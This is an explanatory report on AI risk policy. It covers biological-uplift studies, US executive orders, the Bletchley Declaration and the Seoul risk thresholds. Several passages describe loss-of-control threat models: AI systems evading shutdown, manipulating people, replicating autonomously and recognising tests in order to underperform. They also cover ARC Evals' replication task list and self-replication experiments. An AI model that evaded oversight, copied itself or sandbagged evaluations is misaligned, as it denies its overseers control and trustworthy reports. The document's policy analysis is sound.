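Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest ran the RAND experiment, published in January 2024. Small teams playing malicious groups had seven weeks to plan an attack. Some could use a language model as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts then scored the plans. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with a language model and those made without one.

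OpenAI published a larger test at the end of the same month. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some in each half could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. If anything, the experts gained more, which fits poorly with the order's clause about non-experts. Both studies scored written answers or plans, so they did not test whether anyone could carry out the work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a critical review published that December, called the research nascent and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate biological risk.

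Within months that reassurance had lost much of its support. In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit whose founders include Kevin Esvelt of the MIT exercise, and its partners released the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions cover practical problems that experts learn to solve through experience. Virologists scored about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts. Companies could no longer argue that a model was unlikely to be dangerous because it knew less than a specialist, and no other argument had replaced that one.

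On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, including classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological content. The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In its own small trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar step in July with its ChatGPT agent, and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

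These decisions came 22 and 24 months after Amodei's testimony, close to the start of the period he had forecast. They can't confirm the forecast, because Amodei's own company made one of them and both companies acted without proof of danger. METR's article gives the best defence of this caution, which is that safeguards take months to build and improve with use, so a developer who waits for proof won't have them ready in time.

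### Novices in the laboratory

The first large test of the underlying assumption took place that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model skills a weapon-maker might need. The researchers judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

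The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) managed it, a difference well within chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Using a statistical model that pooled the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even been a slight handicap, but it probably did not make success three times as likely. AI users also got further before they stopped, and did better than the internet group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

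So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed beforehand had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence about a moderate one.

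The experts had overestimated both groups, so the result also corrected their idea of what novices can do unaided. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of a biological disaster converged once people had seen the results and one another's predictions. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The risk does not rise in proportion to uplift, because an attacker also needs materials, time and a motive.

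By contrast, a second study in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI clearly helped novices with written and computer-based problems. Novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet, with correct answers rising from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The RAND and OpenAI experiments of 2024 had not established such a benefit.

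### Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

This is partly because an exam tests a model alone, while a trial tests a person using one. Specialists write exam questions precisely and supply the relevant facts. A novice may not know which question to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and heavy users did no better than light ones on the task where Hong and colleagues could check. In the study of computer-based problems, models working alone often beat novices who had the models' help, so the novices were missing much of what the models could provide.

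Some of the gap also comes from what biologists call tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements. Many commentators took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public.

A later analysis of the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates that reading. It used the participants' notebooks and conversations to re-examine one task, which began with a planning step at the computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had gone to the bench with a workable plan, so the success rate was 41 percent, not 21 percent. Many of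 the others had followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. New releases can remove such errors quickly, while a novice's clumsiness may last for years. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that governments shouldn't rely on inexperience as a security measure. Both teams work for SecureBio, which has warned about AI and biology for years, but other researchers can check the notebook count.

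The figures also measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that estimates from written tests, computer simulations and laboratory work "should not be compared directly". A fourfold gain in answering questions and a 1.4-fold gain in laboratory work can both be correct. The review also recommends separate measurements for lone novices, organised groups, insiders and states, because a state programme gains proportionally less but may be able to do much more with it. The executive order's clause covers only lone novices.

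A trial as large and long as Hong and colleagues' cannot keep up with new model releases. METR estimates that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies therefore still base release decisions on smaller tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a trial in which novices planned with either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the developers used this result as one input to their release decision. RAND and OpenAI had compared AI with the internet, whereas Beam's developers compared one AI with another. If each company compares its model with the last one released, each increase in assistance can look small while the total keeps growing.

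Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found growth in biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", while other abilities grew more steadily. It also notes that some models now recognise tests and may underperform on them, so low scores could be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Mythos did better than three quarters of human experts on one measure, which Anthropic treated as an early indicator rather than proof that the model had crossed the company's higher biological threshold. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology but without a distinct jump over earlier models. An early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it.

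The order's single category of CBRN weapons has also proved imprecise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared people working with and without a model across these fields and found the most worrying uplift in radiological tasks and the least in biological ones. The study covered only one model and relied on experts to mark the answers, but it suggests that evaluators should test each field separately. The order's clause concerned amateurs, but the users were scientists in the five cases from September that Gounder (2026) describes in *Anthropic report*, in which the company blocked worrying biological work with Claude.

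### What Washington kept

The order's most practical measure against biological attack applied to the sale of synthetic DNA rather than to AI. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which screen orders and customers. Biden wanted screening to become normal, arguing that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. The White House issued a screening framework in April 2024, and agencies that fund life sciences research were to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers who followed it. Screening is useful whether or not chatbots turn out to help terrorists, since an attacker needs materials either way. But because the requirement was a condition of federal grants, it did not cover buyers who take no federal money.

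Work on the models moved more slowly. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule for developers but never completed it. In October the White House issued *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum that the order had called for. It assigned the government's AI Safety Institute to test models, with the developers' consent, for abilities including help with biological and chemical weapons.

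Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. This ended the reporting duty and the definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its biological clause. Two months later, the National Academies delivered the study the order had called for. In May Trump told officials to revise or replace the DNA framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In September 2026 Gounder was still describing gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research.

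The Trump administration dropped most of Biden's language about AI safety but repeated the claim about bioweapons with little change. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, warns in its section on biosecurity that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. It recommends that every institution with federal research money use suppliers who screen both orders and customers, that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including help with CBRN weapons. The plan refers to "malicious actors" where Biden's order referred to "non-experts", so it covers trained people too. It contains no threshold, estimate of likelihood or reporting duty, and like Biden's order it cites no study. Biological terrorism was already a familiar threat to national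 security officials, who could accept the danger without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that many countries were continuing dangerous research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He announced that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has never had a system for checking whether members comply. Trump proposed to supply one by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said in passing that AI could be dangerous, but the danger he described came from governments and laboratories, and he presented AI as a way to catch them. He did not explain how software could detect a secret weapons programme without inspectors who have access to the sites. The next day, in the Security Council, his adviser Michael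 Kratsios rejected central international control of AI, which left it unclear who would run the verification system.

The Trump administration returned to testing AI models in 2026, mainly because of concerns about hacking rather than bioweapons. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the administration was embracing evaluations it had once rejected, after an uproar over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that it cited immediate threats to national security as justification. Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed. The Congressional Research Service says several of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, including early government access to the most capable models, which developers grant voluntarily. The new order concentrates on cyberattacks, the second of the three examples of risk in the Biden order's definition of dual-use foundation models.

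## Loss of control in the Bletchley Declaration

Joe Biden's executive order gave the evasion of human control as its third example of a dangerous AI ability. On 1 November 2023, two days after he signed it, 28 countries and the European Union accepted a vaguer version of the same idea in the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit hosted by Britain. British officials had been writing about loss of control since 2021. They described it most precisely a week before the summit, but the declaration was much less precise.

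### One sentence in the 2021 strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for Artificial Intelligence published in September 2021, devotes one sentence to the subject. In it, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and "non-aligned" means its goals differ from those its makers intended. The next paragraph covers dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure.

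The sentence describes a kind of system and a fault in it but no specific harm, since unforeseeable changes could be good. It has no source and no date beyond "long term". Ministers attached two promises, neither with a deadline, as the last of ten actions in the governance chapter. The Office for Artificial Intelligence would coordinate work across departments on long-term risks, and the government would work with defence officials and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The idea was part of British policy more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and before the AI boom gave ministers a reason to act quickly.

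### Sunak and the laboratories

On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was vaguer than the 2021 sentence, because "existential threats" could mean a system beyond human control, an engineered pandemic or something else. The three chief executives soon signed the extinction statement.

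The executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding. Sunak's government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce was meant to study safety, find uses for AI in public services and strengthen British capability, but it soon became best known for evaluating the risks of frontier models.

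### The October papers

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper and several annexes, stressing that the paper did not represent its policy. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, one annex drew on intelligence assessments, but it covered only the period to 2025. The main analysis of loss of control is in the discussion paper and in an annex by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence.

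The UK government's *Frontier AI* distinguishes a gradual loss of control from an active one. In the gradual version, organisations hand decisions to AI, users trust it too much, and taking the decisions back becomes harder until few can do it. The paper compares the difficulty of stopping this process to that of stopping climate change.

In the active version, AI systems themselves work to reduce human control. A system needs the disposition to do this, either because somebody gives it a goal such as preserving itself or because training has left it with unintended goals that would be easier to reach with less human interference. It also needs the capability to succeed against countermeasures, which officials said might come from manipulating people, breaking into computers, or copying itself and adapting online. Even then, they wrote, loss of control would be catastrophic only if the system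 gained power over something important, such as military or financial systems. They called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or badly controlled. It added that "many experts see this as highly unlikely", but did not adopt that judgment itself. British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for a probability of roughly 10 to 20 percent, but the Office did not say whether its experts meant that range. Elsewhere in the annex, it reports that many of them thought the likelihood "very low".

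To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The Office described three routes to disaster. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in a way that harms people. One company's model might come to underlie many key systems and then fail in unexpected ways. People might also become irreversibly dependent on systems they did not understand. The requirement that systems avoid being switched off fits the self-improving system but not dependence, where people could still switch the systems off but doing so would be too harmful.

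The Office also listed abilities that would raise the danger: autonomy, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, recognising tests, and self-improvement. There were no agreed ways to measure them. It wrote five scenarios for 2030, which it said were not predictions. In one, a large company launches what appears to be AGI, and testers can't tell whether the system is hiding something because it knows they are testing it. In another, AI disappoints and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. The experts' estimates for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never.

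### What anyone had observed by 2023

The case for an active loss of control rested mostly on argument. The discussion paper's footnotes cite the concerns of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the extinction statement to support the claim that many experts saw a real possibility of permanent and catastrophic loss of control. To argue that unintended goals could lead to reduced human control, officials relied on Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded RAND's work on AI. Carlsmith split the danger into a chain of premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Officials cited his argument but left out his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which was about 5 percent and which he later raised to more than 10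 percent.

Laboratory experiments supported some of the links. Researchers had repeatedly seen AI systems pursue the wrong goal. In one study that officials cited, Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin, and its score during training could not have revealed the difference. But the catastrophe scenario also requires a system to resist correction, which this one did not do.

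On manipulation, officials cited an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion. Afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Larger models also lied more persuasively in simple deception games. These results show only ability, since the researchers chose the opinion and the rules of the games rewarded lying. On whether AI systems could copy themselves and adapt, the best evidence was an August 2023 study by ARC Evals (now METR), whose AI agents completed only the easiest of a set of relevant tasks. Officials concluded that no existing system could persist and replicate by itself.

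The gradual version had more evidence from everyday life. Medical algorithms had misdiagnosed patients in the United States, and a Deloitte survey found that 43 percent of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that it was always accurate. Officials called such faulty software "misaligned", but they used the word loosely, since a program that gives a wrong diagnosis may just be inaccurate. The examples show that people trust machines too readily, but not that they would be unable to stop using them.

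The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) includes an objection from Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor whom the Office for Science had consulted. He said that extrapolation was "a very inexact process" with results often no better than random. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for AGI, but it is a weaker objection to the two requirements, which apply whenever a sufficiently capable system arrives, if one does.

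### Sunak's version

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented the papers at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely", through what some people call superintelligence. He quoted the extinction statement, which he attributed to hundreds of leading experts, but told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and added that some experts thought it would never happen. No other leader had been so open about likelihood. Von der Leyen had quoted the same statement six weeks earlier as an example of "very real threats". But Sunak left out what his officials had said would have to go wrong for humanity to lose control.

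He justified action by pointing out that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, and said this gave leaders a responsibility to take them seriously. The annex his government had just published gives a reason for caution about that argument. In it, the Office for Science wrote that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies needed investors to believe their models were powerful. A warning that a product might overwhelm humanity also implies that the product is powerful. The warnings could still be sincere, and Hinton, who had left Google that spring, had no product to sell.

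Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would test models itself, so that companies were not "marking their own homework", and ask other countries to agree on what the risks were.

### What 28 countries accepted

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, mentions control twice. It first says that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The attending governments explain that the abilities of frontier models are not fully understood and so are hard to predict. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".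 Later they encourage everyone involved to be open about their plans for limiting harmful abilities, in particular to prevent misuse and "issues of control".

| Text | Words used | Steps or conditions | Likelihood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, strategy, September 2021 | "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" | None | None | None |
| UK government, joint statement, May 2023 | "existential threats" | None | None | Sunak and three company heads |
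| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | "loss of control" | Disposition, capability, and power over important systems | Disputed among experts | Published arguments and small experiments |
| UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | "existential threat" | Outpace safeguards, control critical systems, avoid being switched off | "Highly unlikely" to many experts, but not ruled out | More than 50 experts |
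| Sunak, speech, October 2023 | "lose control of AI completely" | Superintelligence | "Most unlikely" | The extinction statement |
| UK government, declaration, November 2023 | "issues of control" | None | "Potential" only | None |

The declaration does not mention the fear that an AI system might avoid being switched off. Its phrase "issues of control" could equally describe a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The words "extinction", "existential", "superintelligence", "weapon" and "nuclear" do not appear. The declaration is more specific about who should act, giving developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

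The governments were vaguer than the British scientists but also sounded surer. The scientists had admitted ignorance by saying that the evidence couldn't rule out a danger, whereas the declaration's phrase "there is potential for" catastrophic harm reads as a finding. Both statements are true if the probability is above zero, which helps to explain why countries with very different views could accept the declaration's wording. The declaration also left out the scientists' remark that many experts thought the worst outcome highly unlikely. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) went further, reporting that the countries had agreed that AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", words that are not in the declaration.

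The participants included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They agreed on a definition of frontier AI, agreed that it poses serious risks that cross borders, and planned to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and develop policies in each country. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, but they did not have to accept any test, limit or law.

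### What is known about the drafting

Some of the drafting is documented. Britain published its objectives for the summit on 4 September, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Sunak said in advance that he would "push hard" for the first international statement on those risks, and that he had invited China because a serious strategy needed all the leading AI powers. The declaration's definition of frontier AI closely follows the one in the British discussion paper, which is strong evidence that British officials supplied the first draft.

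The rest is inference, because Britain's summit papers include neither drafts nor minutes of the negotiations. They don't show who extended the British definition to cover "relevant specific narrow AI", meaning specialised systems such as those that design proteins, which the discussion paper had expressly left out. The declaration uses "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice, and governments twice reserved the right to act according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Such phrases usually let states join a text without changing their own plans. Promises of help for developing countries and references to existing international forums probably addressed the concerns that Brazil, Ghana and others had raised in the Security Council in July.

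Negotiators probably also softened "loss of control" into "issues of control". Everyone present knew the stronger phrase, because it was the title of one of the summit's roundtables, and the British government used it in its account of the summit a day later. Neither China nor the United States had an obvious reason to refuse the weaker phrase. China's ambassador had told the Security Council that people must be able to press the pause button, and Biden had just signed an order that mentioned the evasion of human control. A simpler explanation is that declarations are short and seldom include footnotes or probabilities, so some of the detail would have been lost even if nobody had objected to it. EU legislators later copied "issues of control" into a recital of the AI Act.

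The summit's roundtable on loss of control was more reassuring about existing AI than the declaration and much bolder about remedies. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the discussion, held on 1 November and led by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. Her group found that current systems were "relatively easily controlled", since they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. It said that they posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anybody could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. The group also repeated the annex's sentence that the evidence could not rule out a future threat, and suggested that governments might soon need greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause".

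### Who set the agenda

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and its largest funder is Open Philanthropy. Many of the movement's members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Politico reported in September 2023 that people linked to effective altruism and to the leading laboratories had gained great influence over Sunak's AI policy. On this view, a small network had persuaded the British government to adopt its priorities, and the laboratories gained because debate about future superintelligence distracts politicians from regulating the products the laboratories sell today.

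Much of the access that AI companies and existential-risk researchers had to the government is publicly documented. Sunak first used the word "existential" in a joint statement with three laboratories. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic. The computer scientist David Krueger, who had signed the extinction statement, spent six months helping to set up the taskforce and its successor, the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the institute. Of the 50 people the Office for Science thanked by name, 15 worked at companies, including seven at Google DeepMind, and two were from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

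The same list weakens the claim that one network controlled the result. Most of the 50 worked at universities or public bodies, and they included sceptics such as Tarassenko. The reviewers of the discussion paper included Bengio and Paul Christiano, the founder of the organisation behind ARC Evals, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The resulting papers report that many experts thought extinction highly unlikely and that companies had reasons to exaggerate, which a captured government would be unlikely to publish. Britain's choice of frontier AI as the summit's subject is harder to defend as neutral, because the taskforce was already working on it and the companies that make it had been involved in discussions since May. It is unknown whether ministers would have chosen differently without that advice.

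Other critics said that speculation about catastrophe was crowding out discussion of harms that AI already caused. Gizmodo's *This AI Safety Summit Is a Doomers Paradise* (2023) predicted that anyone who wanted a practical discussion of near-term harms would be disappointed, and said the discussion paper went "off the deep end" when it turned to future systems. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported similar complaints from experts. The discussion paper gives these critics little support, because its sections on disinformation, jobs and bias come before the section on loss of control. The summit's programme gives them more, because only one of its four roundtables on risk dealt with harms to society. Participants in that roundtable applied the language of catastrophe to known AI systems, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil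 rights, fairness, and equality".

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described work on frontier risks and work on existing harms as "not mutually exclusive". The Government Office for Science had gone further, arguing that measures against today's risks also prepare for some future ones, and that focusing on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear ones "would be inefficient". Officials had also pointed out that a biased model is an example of AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), from Britain's four national academies, asked governments to deal with both immediate harms and existential concerns.

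These replies are right in principle, but officials and money are limited. The declaration lists fairness, bias and privacy among matters that need attention, but its plan for further cooperation covers only frontier risk. The new testing programme and the scientific report also concerned frontier models. On present harms, participants mostly welcomed others' work, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. The main exception was an £80 million programme by Britain, Canada, the United States and others to support AI development in Africa.

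### What the summit produced

The most lasting result for Britain was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in his speech. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes how he turned the taskforce into the institute, with Hogarth still as chair, and gave it the job of testing new frontier models before and after release. It would study risks ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control, which the announcement called an "unlikely but extreme risk". Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the science ministry kept the taskforce's other duties of finding public uses for AI and building up British capability.

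Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament. Its foreword calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Donelan (2023) described the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. That mission is sensible because it calls for measurement first, and scientists could neither demonstrate the danger nor rule it out. By the time the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* appeared in early 2024, the institute had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

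Ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies on the summit's second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists neither China, which had accepted the declaration the day before, nor any Chinese company among the participants. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They would "plan to collaborate" and share results where it was safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. None of this was binding. The tests were to cover national security, safety and harm to society, but loss of control was not named.

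Delegates discussed stronger measures but left them for later meetings. These were a rule that developers must prove a model safe before releasing it, government tests during training, laws to replace voluntary promises, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The off-switch would have directly addressed one of the Office for Science's conditions for disaster.

Britain also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. Sunak had proposed the panel in his speech, modeling it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

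British officials continued to speak cautiously about control. According to the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, spoke in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025 of potential future risks from autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control", a clearer description than the 28 countries had given. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and he placed the danger on "the next frontier", beyond the threats MI5 already faced.

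## Risk thresholds from the Seoul summit to European and American law

The governments at Bletchley Park had agreed that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, but not on what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU took up that question six months later at a summit in Seoul, which South Korea and Britain hosted. On the day it opened, 21 May 2024, the EU's member states gave final approval to the AI Act, and California's legislature was already debating its own bill. Unlike diplomats, who can leave a word like "severe" undefined, legislators who attach fines to it have to specify how much harm they mean and who must report it.

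### Two severe risks

At the summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which mentions only "the broad range of risks" from AI. The next day's Ministerial Statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is much more specific. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They recognised the same of a model able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval.

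Both descriptions include a mechanism and an actor, which in the second is the AI system itself. Ministers added that they meant a model's abilities "without appropriate mitigations", so safeguards do not affect whether a model counts, as in Biden's executive order. The statement gives no threshold, because nobody defined "meaningfully" or "severe". It gives no likelihood beyond "could" and cites no study for either risk, although ministers welcomed the interim version of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

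Evasion of oversight was the only risk for which ministers mentioned a model's "propensity", or tendency, as well as its capability. The distinction matters for designing tests. A model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous whatever its own tendencies, because a person supplies the intention. But a model that could deceive its operators may never do so, so an evaluator has to find out what it does when it has the chance. Ministers acknowledged that this evidence was thin and noted the importance of gathering more.

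The signatories planned to work with companies, universities and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together on the point at which risks become severe. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

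### The evaluators' phrase

ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, introduced the technical term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023, before it entered diplomatic use. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which British officials cited before the Bletchley summit, defines it as the ability of AI agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". A system with all these abilities could pay for its own computers, and its developer could no longer stop it by switching off a server.

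In *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, an ARC Evals researcher tried to turn the idea into a threshold. It concerns an AI system set up in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a little money and a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The system meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, cope with problems and become "plausibly resilient" to attempts to stop it. Because no laboratory can test whether a system would make billions of dollars while hiding from the police, the researcher proposed cautious assumptions, for example that a system able to make a few copies could make many.

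Even with these assumptions, the researcher wrote, the threshold lacked "legibility and reproducibility" because two teams might test the same system and disagree. To fix this, the researcher proposed a list of tasks. Almost any system that met the threshold should be able to open email and cloud-computing accounts, create a Bitcoin wallet and install a small language model. Harder tasks included stealing a simulated student's password with a fake email, and building a booking website for which a client had offered about $2,000. A developer could then promise that none of its models would succeed at more than, say, half of the harder tasks. Ministers in Seoul used the name of the threshold but left out the tasks, so a government that wanted to apply their wording would have to work out the tests again. The list is also dated, since coding agents in 2026 can easily install a small language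 model, which in 2023 was meant to be an informative test.

The words probably reached Seoul through Britain, whose officials already knew the ARC Evals study. Another possible source is a list of "red lines" drawn up in Beijing in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI must never be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later the ministers wrote "without explicit human approval or permission". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the statement had 24 signatories, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs and UK government officials. The overlap in people and wording makes borrowing likely,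 though it doesn't prove it. The scientists had asked for much more than the ministers agreed to, including compulsory registration of large models and a requirement that developers show they would not cross the lines.

Later experiments showed why the definition matters. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems copied themselves to another machine and ran there. ARC Evals had tested parts of replication separately. One of its twelve tasks was to write a new agent that relied on OpenAI's online service, so the "copy" would have stopped working if OpenAI had cut it off. In the 2025 tests, the system had to transfer its full weights, and the copy could run without an internet connection. These tests are stronger evidence of replication, but a system that meets ARC Evals' threshold must also support itself and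 survive opposition. Under the Seoul wording, a government could reasonably argue either that AI had already reached the threshold or that it was still far from it.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to a set of voluntary promises the day before the ministers finished. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more names by February 2025.

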